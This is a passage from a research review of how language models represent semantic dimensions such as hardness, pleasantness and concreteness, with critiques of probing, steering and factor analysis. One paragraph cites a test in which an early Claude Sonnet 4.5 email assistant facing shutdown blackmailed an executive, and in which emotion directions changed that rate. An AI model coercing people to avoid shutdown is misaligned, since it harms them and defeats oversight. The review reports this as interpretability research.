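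At first this barely worked. Llama 3 8B put 53.5 per cent of pairs of foods in the right order, averaged over six tastes, because the descriptions occupied a different part of the space from the names of foods. The researchers therefore trained the model further on 123 properties that GPT-4o had generated. Each property, such as "long river", came with seven examples and four properties that the examples lacked, such as "short river". The training increased this probability:

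P(right property) = exp(*f*₀ · *c* / *T*) / Σ exp(*f*ₖ · *c* / *T*)

Here *c* is the average vector of the seven examples, *f*₀ is the vector of the right property, and the sum covers all five properties. The constant *T* controls how sharply the probability responds to differences between the properties. This training alone raised accuracy on taste to 72.4 per cent. Adding human rankings from other domains, such as odours and music, raised average accuracy only slightly.

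A list of 123 mostly unrelated properties could hardly have taught the model how sweet hundreds of foods are, so most of that knowledge must have been in the model already. But the low score before training means the original model did not place foods along the prototype's direction, so the training created that alignment.

Kumar and colleagues compared the method with training the same models to answer paired questions, such as which of two foods is sweeter. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order:

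| Property | Llama 3 8B, prototypes | Llama 3 8B, paired questions | Mistral 24B, prototypes | Mistral 24B, paired questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste (average of six) | 72.7 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 71.9 |
| Size | 75.3 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 88.0 |
| Mass | 58.4 | 59.6 | 53.6 | 61.4 |
| Height | 78.3 | 83.7 | 65.7 | 92.2 |

The two methods work about equally well for taste, but paired questions work much better for size and height in the larger model. GPT-4.1, with no extra training, got 98 per cent of the size comparisons right. Mineral hardness is also a physical property, so paired questions are probably the better way to check whether a model can order minerals by hardness.

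The prototype method takes much less computation when there are many items. Comparing all 590 foods in the taste data in pairs would take 173,755 questions for each taste, whereas the prototype method needs one vector per food and one for the taste. This difference matters less for justice, which is compared with only ten minerals. The prototype method also gives each item a numerical score. For sweetness, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.75, but they were less accurate for foods of intermediate sweetness. Coffee with sugar scored far too high, and cola scored too low. A concept that belongs near the middle of a hardness scale might be similarly difficult to place.

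No one has tested the method on concepts like justice, and the wording of the prototype would be a problem. "A very hard material" suits granite but not justice, which isn't a material. "A very hard thing" covers both, but "hard" could then also mean "difficult", as in a hard exam.

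## When different scales measure the same thing

A model might place justice above kindness on an axis from "soft" to "hard" because the axis measures hardness, or because it mostly measures how unpleasant or how strong things are. Osgood found that people's ratings mix these qualities too, and a model that learns from human text will probably do the same. Agreement with human ratings of hardness therefore doesn't show that a model has a separate scale of hardness for abstract concepts. The same doubt applies to warmth, weight and roughness.

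### How pleasantness can pass for hardness

Suppose that a researcher projects some abstract nouns onto a hardness axis, and that their positions correlate at 0.60 with human ratings of hardness. Suppose also that the positions and the hardness ratings both correlate at −0.7 with human ratings of pleasantness, so harder concepts tend to be less pleasant. These numbers are invented. A partial correlation estimates how well two measures agree when a third is held constant:

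r(*xy* without *z*) = (*r*xy − *r*xz · *r*yz) / √((1 − *r*xz²)(1 − *r*yz²))

Here *x* is the model's positions, *y* the hardness ratings and *z* the pleasantness ratings. Multiplying −0.7 by −0.7 gives 0.49, so the numerator is 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11 and the denominator is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. The partial correlation is 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22.

If a model's positions matched human hardness ratings only because both track pleasantness, the correlation would still be 0.49, so most of the apparent agreement on hardness can be explained without a hardness scale. With 50 nouns, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.07 to 0.47, which includes zero. The researcher would need about 85 nouns for the interval to exclude zero.

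Even with enough nouns, the partial correlation of 0.22 might not reflect hardness. If the pleasantness ratings are noisy, the formula removes too little of the effect of pleasantness. For example, if two independent sets of these ratings would correlate at only 0.8, correcting for that noise lowers the partial correlation to about −0.03. Strength could also explain the 0.22. If strength correlates at 0.3 with both hardness measures and not at all with pleasantness, removing both strength and pleasantness leaves about 0.05, even without the correction for noise.

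Holding pleasantness constant can also remove some real agreement about hardness. For example, people may find cruelty unpleasant partly because it is hard. A partial correlation is a useful warning, but settling the question requires concepts that are hard and pleasant, or soft and unpleasant.

### Overlapping axes in a model's vectors

Kozlowski and colleagues measured how much such axes overlap in the vectors that Gemma 3 models look up before their first layer. They built 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each from ten pairs of opposites, and used semantic projection to place 301 words on every axis. They compared these positions with ratings from the American survey that Kozlowski and Boutyline later used to study activations. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across axes. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

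The researchers then applied principal components analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the few combinations of scales along which words differ most. Three components accounted for between 40 and 55 per cent of the variation across the 28 axes, compared with about 11 per cent if the axes had been unrelated. The largest component ran from bad to good in all three Gemma models, and another roughly matched Osgood's activity. The remaining one, which the researchers called vibrancy, separated words like "plain" from words like "spicy". Osgood's potency did not clearly reappear.

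Axes that correlate in the human survey also tend to correlate in the model, and across all pairs of axes the match between the two sets of correlations is 0.82. The axes are still far from identical. Many pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Even at 0.3, the part of one axis perpendicular to the other has about 95 per cent of the axis's full length. The vectors could therefore contain a separate hardness direction, but the low similarity doesn't show that the perpendicular part of the hardness axis tracks hardness.

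When the researchers removed the overlap by rescaling the space to make its main directions independent, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. People's own ratings mix these properties, so a model with no overlap at all would match those ratings less well.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the overlap affects what a model writes. They shifted a word's vector along one axis by 35 per cent of the vector's length, restored the original length, and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. In their example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also makes the model associate it more with "kind". These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two axes. For the most closely aligned pairs, the side effects averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and were weaker in the two larger ones.

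Some of this follows from geometry. If two axes have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving a vector along one also moves it 30 per cent as far along the other. In the experiment, the model's answers followed this geometry. So if a researcher pushes justice along a hardness axis and the model matches it with harder things, the reason may be that justice has become less pleasant instead. The study covers only the vectors at the model's input, and later layers might separate properties that overlap there.

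### Moral, grammatical and economic goodness

Since people mix hardness with pleasantness, a model that does the same may only be copying them. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) avoids this problem by studying properties that people keep apart. For example, a good deed and a good sentence are good in unrelated ways, although English uses the same word for both.

The researchers wrote sentences about 17 actions, seven of them morally good, three neutral and seven bad. Each action appeared in four versions, from flawless grammar to four or more errors, which made 68 sentences. For example, the flawless version of one sentence is "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life", and the worst is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". A second set of 68 sentences described the same actions and mentioned an irrelevant object at one of four prices, such as a cheap or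 an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

To validate the first set, one group of 67 native English speakers rated how moral the actions were, and another 67 rated the grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, the flawless kidney sentence scored 8.9 for grammar and 9.1 for morality. The least grammatical version scored −7.0 and 8.7. Across all 68 sentences the two ratings correlated at only 0.05, so people do separate them. The researchers used retail prices as the standard for economic value, so they had no evidence that people would ignore the moral setting when judging what a watch is worth.

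The table shows how the models' ratings of grammar and economic value correlated with the proper standard and with morality:

| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with morality | Value ratings with price | Value ratings with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
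| Mistral Small 24B | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

Morality affected how GPT-3.5, Qwen and Gemma rated grammar. Qwen gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.8 for grammar, but gave 9.3 to a sentence about paying for clean water, even though that sentence contains an error as the paper quotes it. Bad grammar barely affected any model's moral ratings. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept grammar and morality about as separate as people did. All these models are old now, but the pattern suggests that more capable models mix the two less, at least in their written answers.

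The results for price are harder to interpret. When the open models rated the objects alone, their ratings correlated with price at 0.76 to 0.81. The correlation fell to 0.37 or less when the objects appeared in the sentences. But GPT-4o mini's ratings, which were unrelated to morality, still had a correlation with price of only 0.48, so something besides morality must have made the objects hard to value in context.

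In the most troubling result for semantic projection, an axis meant to measure grammar mainly measured morality. Cho and colleagues built the axis from phrases such as "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" in an OpenAI model that produces vectors for whole texts. Positions on it correlated at 0.14 with human ratings of grammar and at 0.68 with human ratings of morality. The axis had sensible poles, so the problem could be noticed only because the sentences varied grammar and morality separately.

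The researchers then intervened in the three open models. They built a morality direction *d*, of length 1, from other sentences, and changed each activation *x* at a given layer as follows:

*x*′ = *x* − α(*d · x*)*d*

Setting α = 1 removes the activation's component along the direction, and α = 2 reverses it. Removing the component in Qwen's middle layers lowered the model's agreement with people on a separate set of moral scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68, so the model did use the direction for moral judgement. Agreement on grammar rose in the same layers. The correlation between value ratings and price rose from 0.20 to 0.55 in the most favourable layer.

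Qwen therefore had separate information about grammar and price that morality had been obscuring. Pleasantness could obscure a hardness scale in the same way. Reversing the direction also helped, which is a little surprising because a full reversal might have biased the ratings the other way. The relation between morality and economic value also changed across Qwen's layers. Positions on the two directions correlated at 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one, so a conclusion drawn from a single layer could be badly wrong.

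Cho and colleagues had suspected that the mixing came from the final stages of training, in which people or other models reward preferred answers, because such rewards don't distinguish one kind of good from another. But they found correlated directions even in models without this training. Predicting text is evidently enough to produce some overlap, though the later training changed the amount of overlap considerably in Gemma and Mistral.

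### Letters and personality traits

Scales may overlap most when the thing being rated has no physical properties. In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, Zhao (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate 8,714 invented words on nine scales, including size, weight, texture and pleasantness. The words came in pairs that differed in one letter, such as "brev" and "brov", so Zhao could calculate a profile for each of the 26 letters.

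Across letters, size and weight correlated at 0.95, and pleasantness and roughness at −0.95. Two scales that correlate this strongly share about 90 per cent of their variation, so we learn little from a letter's roughness if we already know its pleasantness. Zhao therefore treats a letter's profile as one position in a space of correlated scales instead of nine separate scores. Averaging over many words removes noise, which makes the correlations look stronger than they would for single words.

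The correlation between size and weight could come from knowledge of the physical world, since large things are usually heavier. The correlation between roughness and unpleasantness is harder to explain this way, because rough things are not nearly as reliably unpleasant. The models had no surface to consider, so they may have answered the question about texture by judging how nice the word sounded. Abstract concepts have no surface either, so a model asked about the roughness of envy could do the same.

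When 688 English speakers chose between randomly drawn pairs of words covering all 220 letter contrasts, they picked the word the models had predicted 65.7 per cent of the time. People were asked about only one scale for each contrast, the one on which the models differed most. Someone who chose the less pleasant word when asked which was rougher would usually have matched the models' predictions, so the experiment can't show that people or models distinguish roughness from unpleasantness.

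In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B respond to everyday situations in the role of fictional characters with opposite traits. For each of 385 traits, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for one pole from the average for the other. Although they computed each direction separately, two components accounted for 59 per cent of the variation among them. One (37 per cent) concerned competence and included knowledgeable–ignorant and precise–vague. The other (22 per cent) concerned warmth and included warm–cold, kind–cruel and joyful–miserable.

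The researchers correlated every pair of traits in the model and in 77 million human ratings of fictional characters, and the two sets of correlations matched at 0.76. Removing the competence component from every direction lowered the match to 0.61, so one general factor cannot explain all of it. The variation among the model's 385 directions was spread as if across about five equally important dimensions, though it took 21 components to capture 90 per cent of it.

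These results count against the idea that models have only a single scale from bad to good, because the model largely separates competence from warmth even though both are good. They are not evidence of a separate scale for physical warmth. The warm–cold direction is related to friendliness and cheerfulness, and nothing in the study connects it to temperature, so a model could place kindness at the warm end without comparing it to anything hot.

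### Are the factors real things?

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, object to this whole way of studying models. They argue that researchers mistake statistical summaries for real things, an error called reification. Their main precedent is intelligence testing, where early twentieth-century psychologists found that scores on different tests correlated, used factor analysis to extract a common factor called *g*, and treated *g* as the cause of the scores. As the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out, one can extract a factor from any set of variables. Weatherby and colleagues imagine extracting one from oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

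They regard sparse autoencoders as a modern form of factor analysis, with the added problem that researchers often have a language model name the features. In one of their examples, the label "numeric values and related words" was applied to a sentence about Homer and an epic journey. Recht (2026) adds in *Language Models and Automated Reification* that labels in ordinary language make the process feel like discovery, even though nobody has done the interpretation.

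Naming a factor involves a good deal of judgement. In the survey data that Kozlowski and colleagues analysed, the scales most closely tied to one component were passive–active and slow–fast, which suggests activity. They interpreted it as power because the words included "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other. The leading factors also depend on what researchers measure. Scales for words in general produced goodness and vibrancy, while scales for personality produced competence and warmth.

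Another reason for caution is mathematical. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) treats factor analysis as a case where the evidence doesn't determine the theory. Suppose that hardness ratings equal 0.6 times strength minus 0.5 times goodness, plus noise, and that strength and goodness are uncorrelated and have equal variance. We can replace these factors with "heroism" (strength plus goodness, divided by √2) and "menace" (strength minus goodness, divided by √2). Hardness then equals 0.07 times heroism plus 0.78 times menace, plus the same noise. Both descriptions fit the ratings equally well, but hardness is a mixture of strength and goodness in the first and almost pure menace in the second.

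The objection is strongest against components that researchers name after looking at them. It is weaker against an axis from "soft" to "hard", because the researcher chooses the name in advance and human ratings can show that it is wrong. Cho and colleagues used such ratings to discover that their grammar axis mainly measured morality.

One reply to the objection is that a real pattern should predict new data. *Refactor Analysis* (Hardy, 2026) proposes judging a factor by how well it predicts the original table of responses, instead of only the correlations calculated from that table. Geng and colleagues tested their directions on new data by projecting lines of dialogue from 256 characters who weren't used to build the directions, then comparing the results with human ratings of those characters. The median correlation across all 385 traits was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for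 95 per cent of characters. A factor extracted from oak trees and boat speeds would not predict new data this well. But prediction can't show that a factor has the right name, since a pleasantness axis mislabelled "hardness" would also predict new hardness ratings fairly well.

Interventions also suggest that a direction can be more than a summary of correlations. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a test in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that it faced shutdown and blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of cases. Strengthening a direction labelled "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening one labelled "calm" lowered it. A summary of correlations would not be expected to change behaviour in the way its label suggests. Geng and colleagues ran no such test, so it remains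 unknown whether Qwen uses the directions they found.

Weatherby and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Anthropic researchers fixed the value of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and Claude then described itself as the bridge. They accept this as a step towards controlling the model but not as evidence that the feature is a concept. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* makes the related point that researchers must define their variables before they can test causes, and that this step is subjective. A direction labelled "desperate" might represent urgency, for example, and the blackmail result alone would not reveal the mistake. Interventions can show that a direction is more than a statistical artefact, but to test whether its label is right, researchers must also check what else the intervention changes.

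### What would show a distinct dimension

A distinct hardness scale need not be independent of pleasantness. Height and weight are different properties of people even though they correlate. What matters is whether the model follows hardness when the two conflict. Researchers could look for this with concepts such as these, once human ratings had confirmed where each belongs:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
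|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | integrity, courage | cruelty, tyranny |
| **Soft** | kindness, mercy | cowardice, flattery |

A model that relies on pleasantness will group integrity with mercy and cowardice with tyranny. A model that relies on hardness will group integrity with tyranny and mercy with cowardice, but so will one that relies on strength, because the hard concepts in the table are also the strong ones. Hardness and strength are easy to separate among physical things, since a flood is strong and soft while an eggshell is weak and hard. Abstract concepts that separate them may be much harder to find. If people always rate abstract concepts the same on hardness as on strength, then they have no separate scale of hardness for a model to match.

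Another test is to modify a single concept and compare how its scores change. *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2024) discusses tests that can reject the claim that one underlying factor produces several measurements. If one factor produces both hardness and unpleasantness scores, anything that acts through that factor must change both in a fixed ratio. Freezing butter makes it much harder but barely less pleasant, while letting it go rancid makes it much less pleasant but barely harder. If a model's scores for "frozen butter" and "rancid butter" differ from its scores for "butter" in these ways, a single factor can't explain both scores. "Strict justice" and "corrupt justice" would be a comparable pair for an abstract concept.

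Researchers could then intervene on the part of the hardness axis that doesn't overlap with pleasantness. If *d* is the hardness axis and *p* is a pleasantness axis of length 1, that part is:

*d*′ = *d* − (*d · p*)*p*

Adding *d*′ to the activation for "justice" should make the model match it with harder things without making it seem less pleasant. Adding *p* should make it seem more pleasant without changing its hardness matches. The same subtraction can remove strength if the researcher first makes the strength axis perpendicular to *p*. If *d*′ has no effect on hardness answers, or changes pleasantness just as much, the original axis gives no evidence of a separate scale. None of the studies above ran this test on hardness.

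The result with the rescaled space is a reason for caution in judging *d*′. Positions along *d*′ will probably agree less well with ordinary human ratings of hardness, because those ratings also contain some pleasantness. A fair comparison would remove pleasantness and strength from the human ratings in the same way, and use enough raters that what remains is more than noise.

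## Concreteness as a graded dimension across a model's layers

Several groups have tracked concreteness across a model's layers, which no one has done for hardness. People have rated the concreteness of tens of thousands of words, so it is the best dimension for testing how finely a model's activations separate abstract concepts from one another.

### Literal and figurative uses of the same noun

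A word has one published concreteness rating, but its concreteness depends on how it is used. "Ladder" refers to a physical object when someone climbs a ladder to reach a shelf, but not when someone climbs the corporate ladder. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, used such contrasts to study Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-OSS 20B. They had GPT-5.1 write one literal and one figurative sentence for each of 600 very concrete nouns. Two people checked the sentences and rejected 28 of the figurative ones, and the researchers kept 500 pairs. Both sentences in a pair contain the same noun, so the noun alone can't distinguish them.

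These models process text from left to right, so the activation for "chain" in "the chain of events" can't reflect the words that follow it. The researchers therefore followed each sentence with a question asking how concrete the noun was on a scale from 1 to 5, and recorded the activation at the last token. They trained a probe on 25,000 Wikipedia sentences to predict the noun's published rating from this activation. The probe was a small neural network, which is more flexible than a linear probe.

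Its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model, when the prompt included the sentence, and at 0.98 in all four models when the prompt contained only the noun. The ratings that the models wrote out correlated much less closely, at 0.58 to 0.70, so the activations contain information that the answers don't fully reflect.

0.98 is suspiciously high. Only about 25 people rated each word, and chance differences between groups of that size would limit even a perfect predictor to roughly 0.98. The 25,000 sentences contain just 15,853 different nouns, and Ghosh and Jiang do not mention keeping repeated nouns out of the test set. The probe may therefore have been trained on some of the test nouns.

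For nouns alone, the correlation was high from the first layers onwards. For nouns in sentences, it peaked early and then declined, which the researchers attribute to the influence of context. A figurative use should move a noun away from its published rating. On the 500 pairs, the probe placed literal uses above the published rating and figurative uses below it from about the second layer. The difference was smaller for verbs, as in "grasped the ball" and "grasped the opportunity".

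### One direction for all the layers

To find a direction for concreteness, Ghosh and Jiang took 2,256 sentences with nouns rated 4 or higher and 2,116 with nouns rated 2 or lower. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the abstract nouns from the average for the concrete ones. They stacked these difference vectors as the rows of a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the single direction, *u*, that best summarises the differences across all layers. The concreteness score of an activation *h* is *u · h*.

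On the 500 pairs, the area under the ROC curve reached about 90 per cent in the middle layers and stayed there until the last layer. The researchers conclude that models compress concreteness into one dimension, starting in the middle layers (somewhat earlier in GPT-OSS).

The method can't fully support that conclusion. It computes only one vector per layer, so it can't detect a second dimension of concreteness within a layer. It also gives more weight to layers with longer vectors. Activations usually grow as they pass through a model, and Ghosh and Jiang do not report rescaling them. Suppose a model has two layers, and the difference vector is (1, 0) at the early layer and (0, 5) at the late one. The first direction of the decomposition will be (0, 1). The early layer separates concrete from abstract nouns along (1, 0), but a score based on (0, 1) won't detect this. The improvement in the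 middle layers may therefore occur partly because the activations there begin to resemble those of the late layers.

Ghosh and Jiang also found that using two, three or four directions gave worse results than using one, which they take as further evidence of a single dimension. But they averaged the scores on all the directions, so a weak direction counted as much as the strongest. A fairer test would use a classifier with a learned weight for each direction.

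### Classification and steering

The direction is useful even if concreteness has more than one dimension. Ghosh and Jiang applied it, without further training, to six collections of literal and figurative sentences, this time using the activation at the noun itself. The table gives the area under the curve for Llama, in per cent, next to that of a classifier trained on each collection with all 4,096 numbers in the activation:

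| Type of figurative language | Collection | Single direction | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | MAGPIE | 95.2 | 98.5 |
| Idiom | EPIE | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| Metaphor | VUA | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| Metaphor | MUNCH | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| Metonymy | ConMeC | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Metonymy | MetFuse | 85.7 | 96.3 |

Metonymy uses the name of one thing for another connected with it, as in "the church joined the movement". The members of a church are as concrete as the building, so a concreteness direction should do worse on metonymy than on metaphors. On ConMeC the trained classifier also did badly, so that result is hard to interpret. The MetFuse result is more informative, because the trained classifier detected metonymy there much better than the single direction did. This suggests that the direction is not just a general detector of figurative language.

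For the steering test, the researchers asked each model to rewrite a sentence clearly and naturally while they either added 40*u* to its activations, to push towards the concrete end, or subtracted it, to push towards the abstract end. Depending on the model, subtracting made 9 to 15 of 100 literal sentences figurative, whereas none became figurative without steering. Adding made 67 to 75 of 100 figurative sentences literal, compared with 39 to 52 without steering.

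The push clearly changes the writing, but perhaps not by changing how concrete the noun is. In one example, "She struggled to push the heavy door open" became "The heavy door battled her attempts to push it open". The door is equally solid in both sentences, and only the style differs. The direction may therefore control how figuratively a model writes. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the direction may also encode properties that correlate with concreteness, and they report no comparison with pushes in random directions.

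In *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) found the individual neurons that contributed most to predicting concreteness and set their activations to zero. (Zhaoqian Yao did not work on the size studies.) In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the correlation between the model's concreteness ratings and people's from 0.47 to 0.19, compared with 0.42 after the same treatment of random neurons. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.66, compared with 0.70 for random neurons. Gemma's ratings thus seem to depend heavily on a limited set of neurons, while Qwen may spread the information more widely.

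### Choosing a layer

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained linear probes for 58 properties of words, including concreteness, at every layer of ten models. Five were encoders, which process text in both directions, and five were decoders, which process it from left to right as chatbots do. The probes predicted word frequency best in earlier layers, and concreteness and valence best in later ones. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model.

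A later peak in probe performance is consistent with the finding that concreteness is present from the first layers, because a property can be readable early and still become somewhat easier to read later. When the word appeared in a sentence, the probes kept 80 to 90 per cent of their best performance across much of the network. The choice of layer therefore matters less than one would expect from the peaks alone, as long as researchers avoid the end of the model.

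The advice to avoid the end is firmer for decoders than for encoders, because of how Tikhomirova and Wulff scored their probes:

selectivity = *R*² (real ratings) − *R*² (shuffled ratings)

*R*² is the share of the variation in ratings that a probe predicts. It is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average for every word, and with shuffled ratings it went as low as −0.58. Selectivity subtracts the *R*² for shuffled ratings, so a layer can score well partly because its probe fails badly on them. This hardly mattered in decoders, where the last fifth of the layers contained fewer than 1 per cent of the best results on either measure. In encoders, the last fifth contained 7 per cent of the best results when measured by selectivity and 30 per cent when measured by plain *R*².

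### Why the abstract end is hardest

Distinguishing the concreteness of "justice" from that of "granite" is much easier than distinguishing it from that of "kindness". *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) tested both kinds of distinction in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes. Linear probes separated the most abstract words from the most concrete ones with high accuracy even in shallow layers. Finer distinctions were easiest in the middle of the scale, harder at the concrete end and hardest at the abstract end. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

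Justice and kindness both belong near the abstract end of the concreteness scale. If a probe rates one as slightly more concrete than the other, the difference could easily be noise, even if the probe almost never confuses an idea with an object. A hardness probe could do better at ranking abstract concepts, because they may differ more in how hard they seem than in how concrete they are. Researchers would have to test it on abstract concepts alone to find out.

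The difficulty may come from the words and not the models. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, studied 500 very abstract nouns, 500 very concrete ones and 500 from the middle of the concreteness scale that Brysbaert and colleagues used. They trained a classifier to tell these groups apart using people's ratings of the nouns' sensory and emotional qualities, along with frequency, number of senses and word associations. The classifier, which involved no language model, separated abstract from concrete nouns with 98 per cent accuracy and middle from concrete nouns with 93 per cent, but middle from abstract nouns with only 75 per cent.

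Abstract nouns are therefore less distinct from their neighbours on the scale, even in data from people. This makes sense if the scale measures how perceptible something is, because two things that nobody can see, hear or touch are about equally perceptible.

### A gradient or two clusters

A model could arrange words along a gradient of concreteness or sort them into two groups, and most results so far fit either possibility. Ghosh and Jiang built their direction from nouns near the two ends of the scale and tested it on literal and figurative uses, so neither step involved words of intermediate concreteness.

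A high correlation is limited evidence of a gradient. If ratings were spread evenly along the scale, a score with only two values, one for each half, would correlate with them at 0.87. The correlations for nouns in sentences, 0.82 to 0.92, are close to that. The correlation for nouns alone, 0.98, is well above it, but repeated nouns may have inflated it.

The ease of distinctions in the middle of the scale is a further clue. If a model's scores rose in a straight line with human ratings, and the noise were the same everywhere, equal differences in rating would be equally easy to detect at any point. Suppose instead that the scores follow an S-shaped curve:

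score = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(*c* − 3)))

Here *c* is the human rating, from 1 to 5. Words rated 2.75 and 3.25 score 0.38 and 0.62 on average, while words rated 1.25 and 1.75 score only 0.03 and 0.08. If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a probe can correctly sort 89 per cent of words from the first pair of ratings, but only 59 per cent from the second. If scores rose in a straight line from 0 to 1 across the rating scale, it would correctly sort 73 per cent for either pair.

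If the comparisons covered similar ranges of ratings, we would therefore expect two loose clusters with some words in between to make comparisons easier in the middle of the scale. The curve is symmetrical, though, so it can't explain why the abstract end was harder than the concrete end. The finding by Knupleš and colleagues that abstract nouns resemble mid-scale nouns may help explain this difference.

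Yet the full activations show little sign of clusters. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, sorted 8,000 words into five groups by rounding their concreteness ratings. They calculated a silhouette score, which compares a word's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means the groups overlap. In two Llama models, the group averages ranged from −0.04 to 0.08, and only the most concrete group was clearly above zero. This does not rule out clusters along a single direction, which might not affect the score much because words differ in so many other ways.

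Human concreteness ratings may be less graded than they look. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, found that the average rating of nearly every word in the middle of the scale misrepresents the judgements behind it. "Deed", for example, can mean a legal document or a heroic act. If half the raters gave it a 1 and half a 5, its average would be 3, even though nobody chose 3. A model that gives "deed" an intermediate position might likewise be mixing two senses rather than representing something partly perceptible.

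Ciria, Arias-Trejo and colleagues (2026) defend the graded view in *Predicting Conceptual Concreteness from Sensorimotor Information Using Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network predicted graded concreteness from ratings of sensory and bodily experience, and words with several meanings did not account for its performance. They also found that disagreement among raters contained useful information.

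The best test of a gradient in a language model would use words that raters agree belong in the middle of the scale, but Pollock found only a handful of nouns with an average near 3 and a standard deviation even slightly below 1. Researchers could instead collect new ratings of nouns in sentences that fix their meaning, then test whether the model's scores follow those ratings between the extremes. Ghosh and Jiang list their lack of such human ratings as a limitation.

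### How wording changes the result

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In Ghosh and Jiang's tests, the correlation with human ratings was about 0.98 when the noun was the last word in the prompt, but around 0.80 when several words followed it. Their main experiments used the prompt with the highest correlation, so the results show what is possible under favourable conditions.

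Tikhomirova and Wulff compared presenting a word alone, putting it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and averaging its activations over 50 sentences from the web. Both kinds of context improved the probes for all 58 properties, raising median selectivity by 0.11. Averaging over 50 sentences worked best, but the researchers consider the question nearly as good, and it needs far less computation.

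Informal experiments with Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, suggest that abstract concepts are more sensitive to wording than concrete ones. The experiments used a sparse autoencoder to find which features were active for ten abstract terms, such as "censorship", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone". The overlap between the groups was the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. It was about 0.10 at first, but some of this sharp separation came from the wording, because the abstract prompts mentioned debates and the concrete ones mentioned components. With the same neutral wording for both groups, the overlap was roughly 0.2, and in Wikipedia sentences it was about 0.33.

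Single words without any prompt gave an overlap of 0.15, so the separation doesn't depend on having a full sentence. However, a feature's preference for abstract or concrete terms in single words had a correlation of only 0.21 with its preference in full prompts, so different features evidently produced much of the separation in the two cases. Across five wordings, 57 features consistently favoured concrete terms and only 18 favoured abstract ones. With so few terms, some of these features reflected coincidences, such as the letter "m" appearing in several concrete words. The experiments are too small to be conclusive, but they support using several wordings for a concept like justice.

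### Training on images and resemblance to people

If people learn what is concrete through their senses, training on images might make a model's concreteness scale more like a person's. Roy and colleagues tested this by comparing text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 vision models built on them, using only text prompts. The vision models answered more questions correctly (77.5 against 68.0 per cent for the smaller pair, and 85.5 against 78.8 for the larger), and their advantage grew with the average concreteness of the words in the question.

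The growing advantage may be due to one model's trouble with the answer format. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, the smaller text-only model scored 35 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the model was probably failing to handle the format. Because PIQA questions are about everyday objects, this failure would exaggerate the advantage on concrete questions. In the larger pair, the second-biggest gain was on questions about social situations, where images seem less likely to help.

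The researchers also found that the vision models' concreteness ratings were closer to people's, especially for concrete words. But the prompt asked for ratings from 1 to 7, while people had rated the words from 1 to 5, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. In the smaller pair of models, words of similar concreteness had activations that were closer together in the vision model than in the text-only model, but this held at every level of concreteness, including the most abstract. The most concrete words stood out slightly more from the others in the text-only model.

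A fourth comparison concerned attention entropy, which measures how widely a word's attention is spread over the rest of the text:

*H* = −Σ *A*ⱼ log *A*ⱼ

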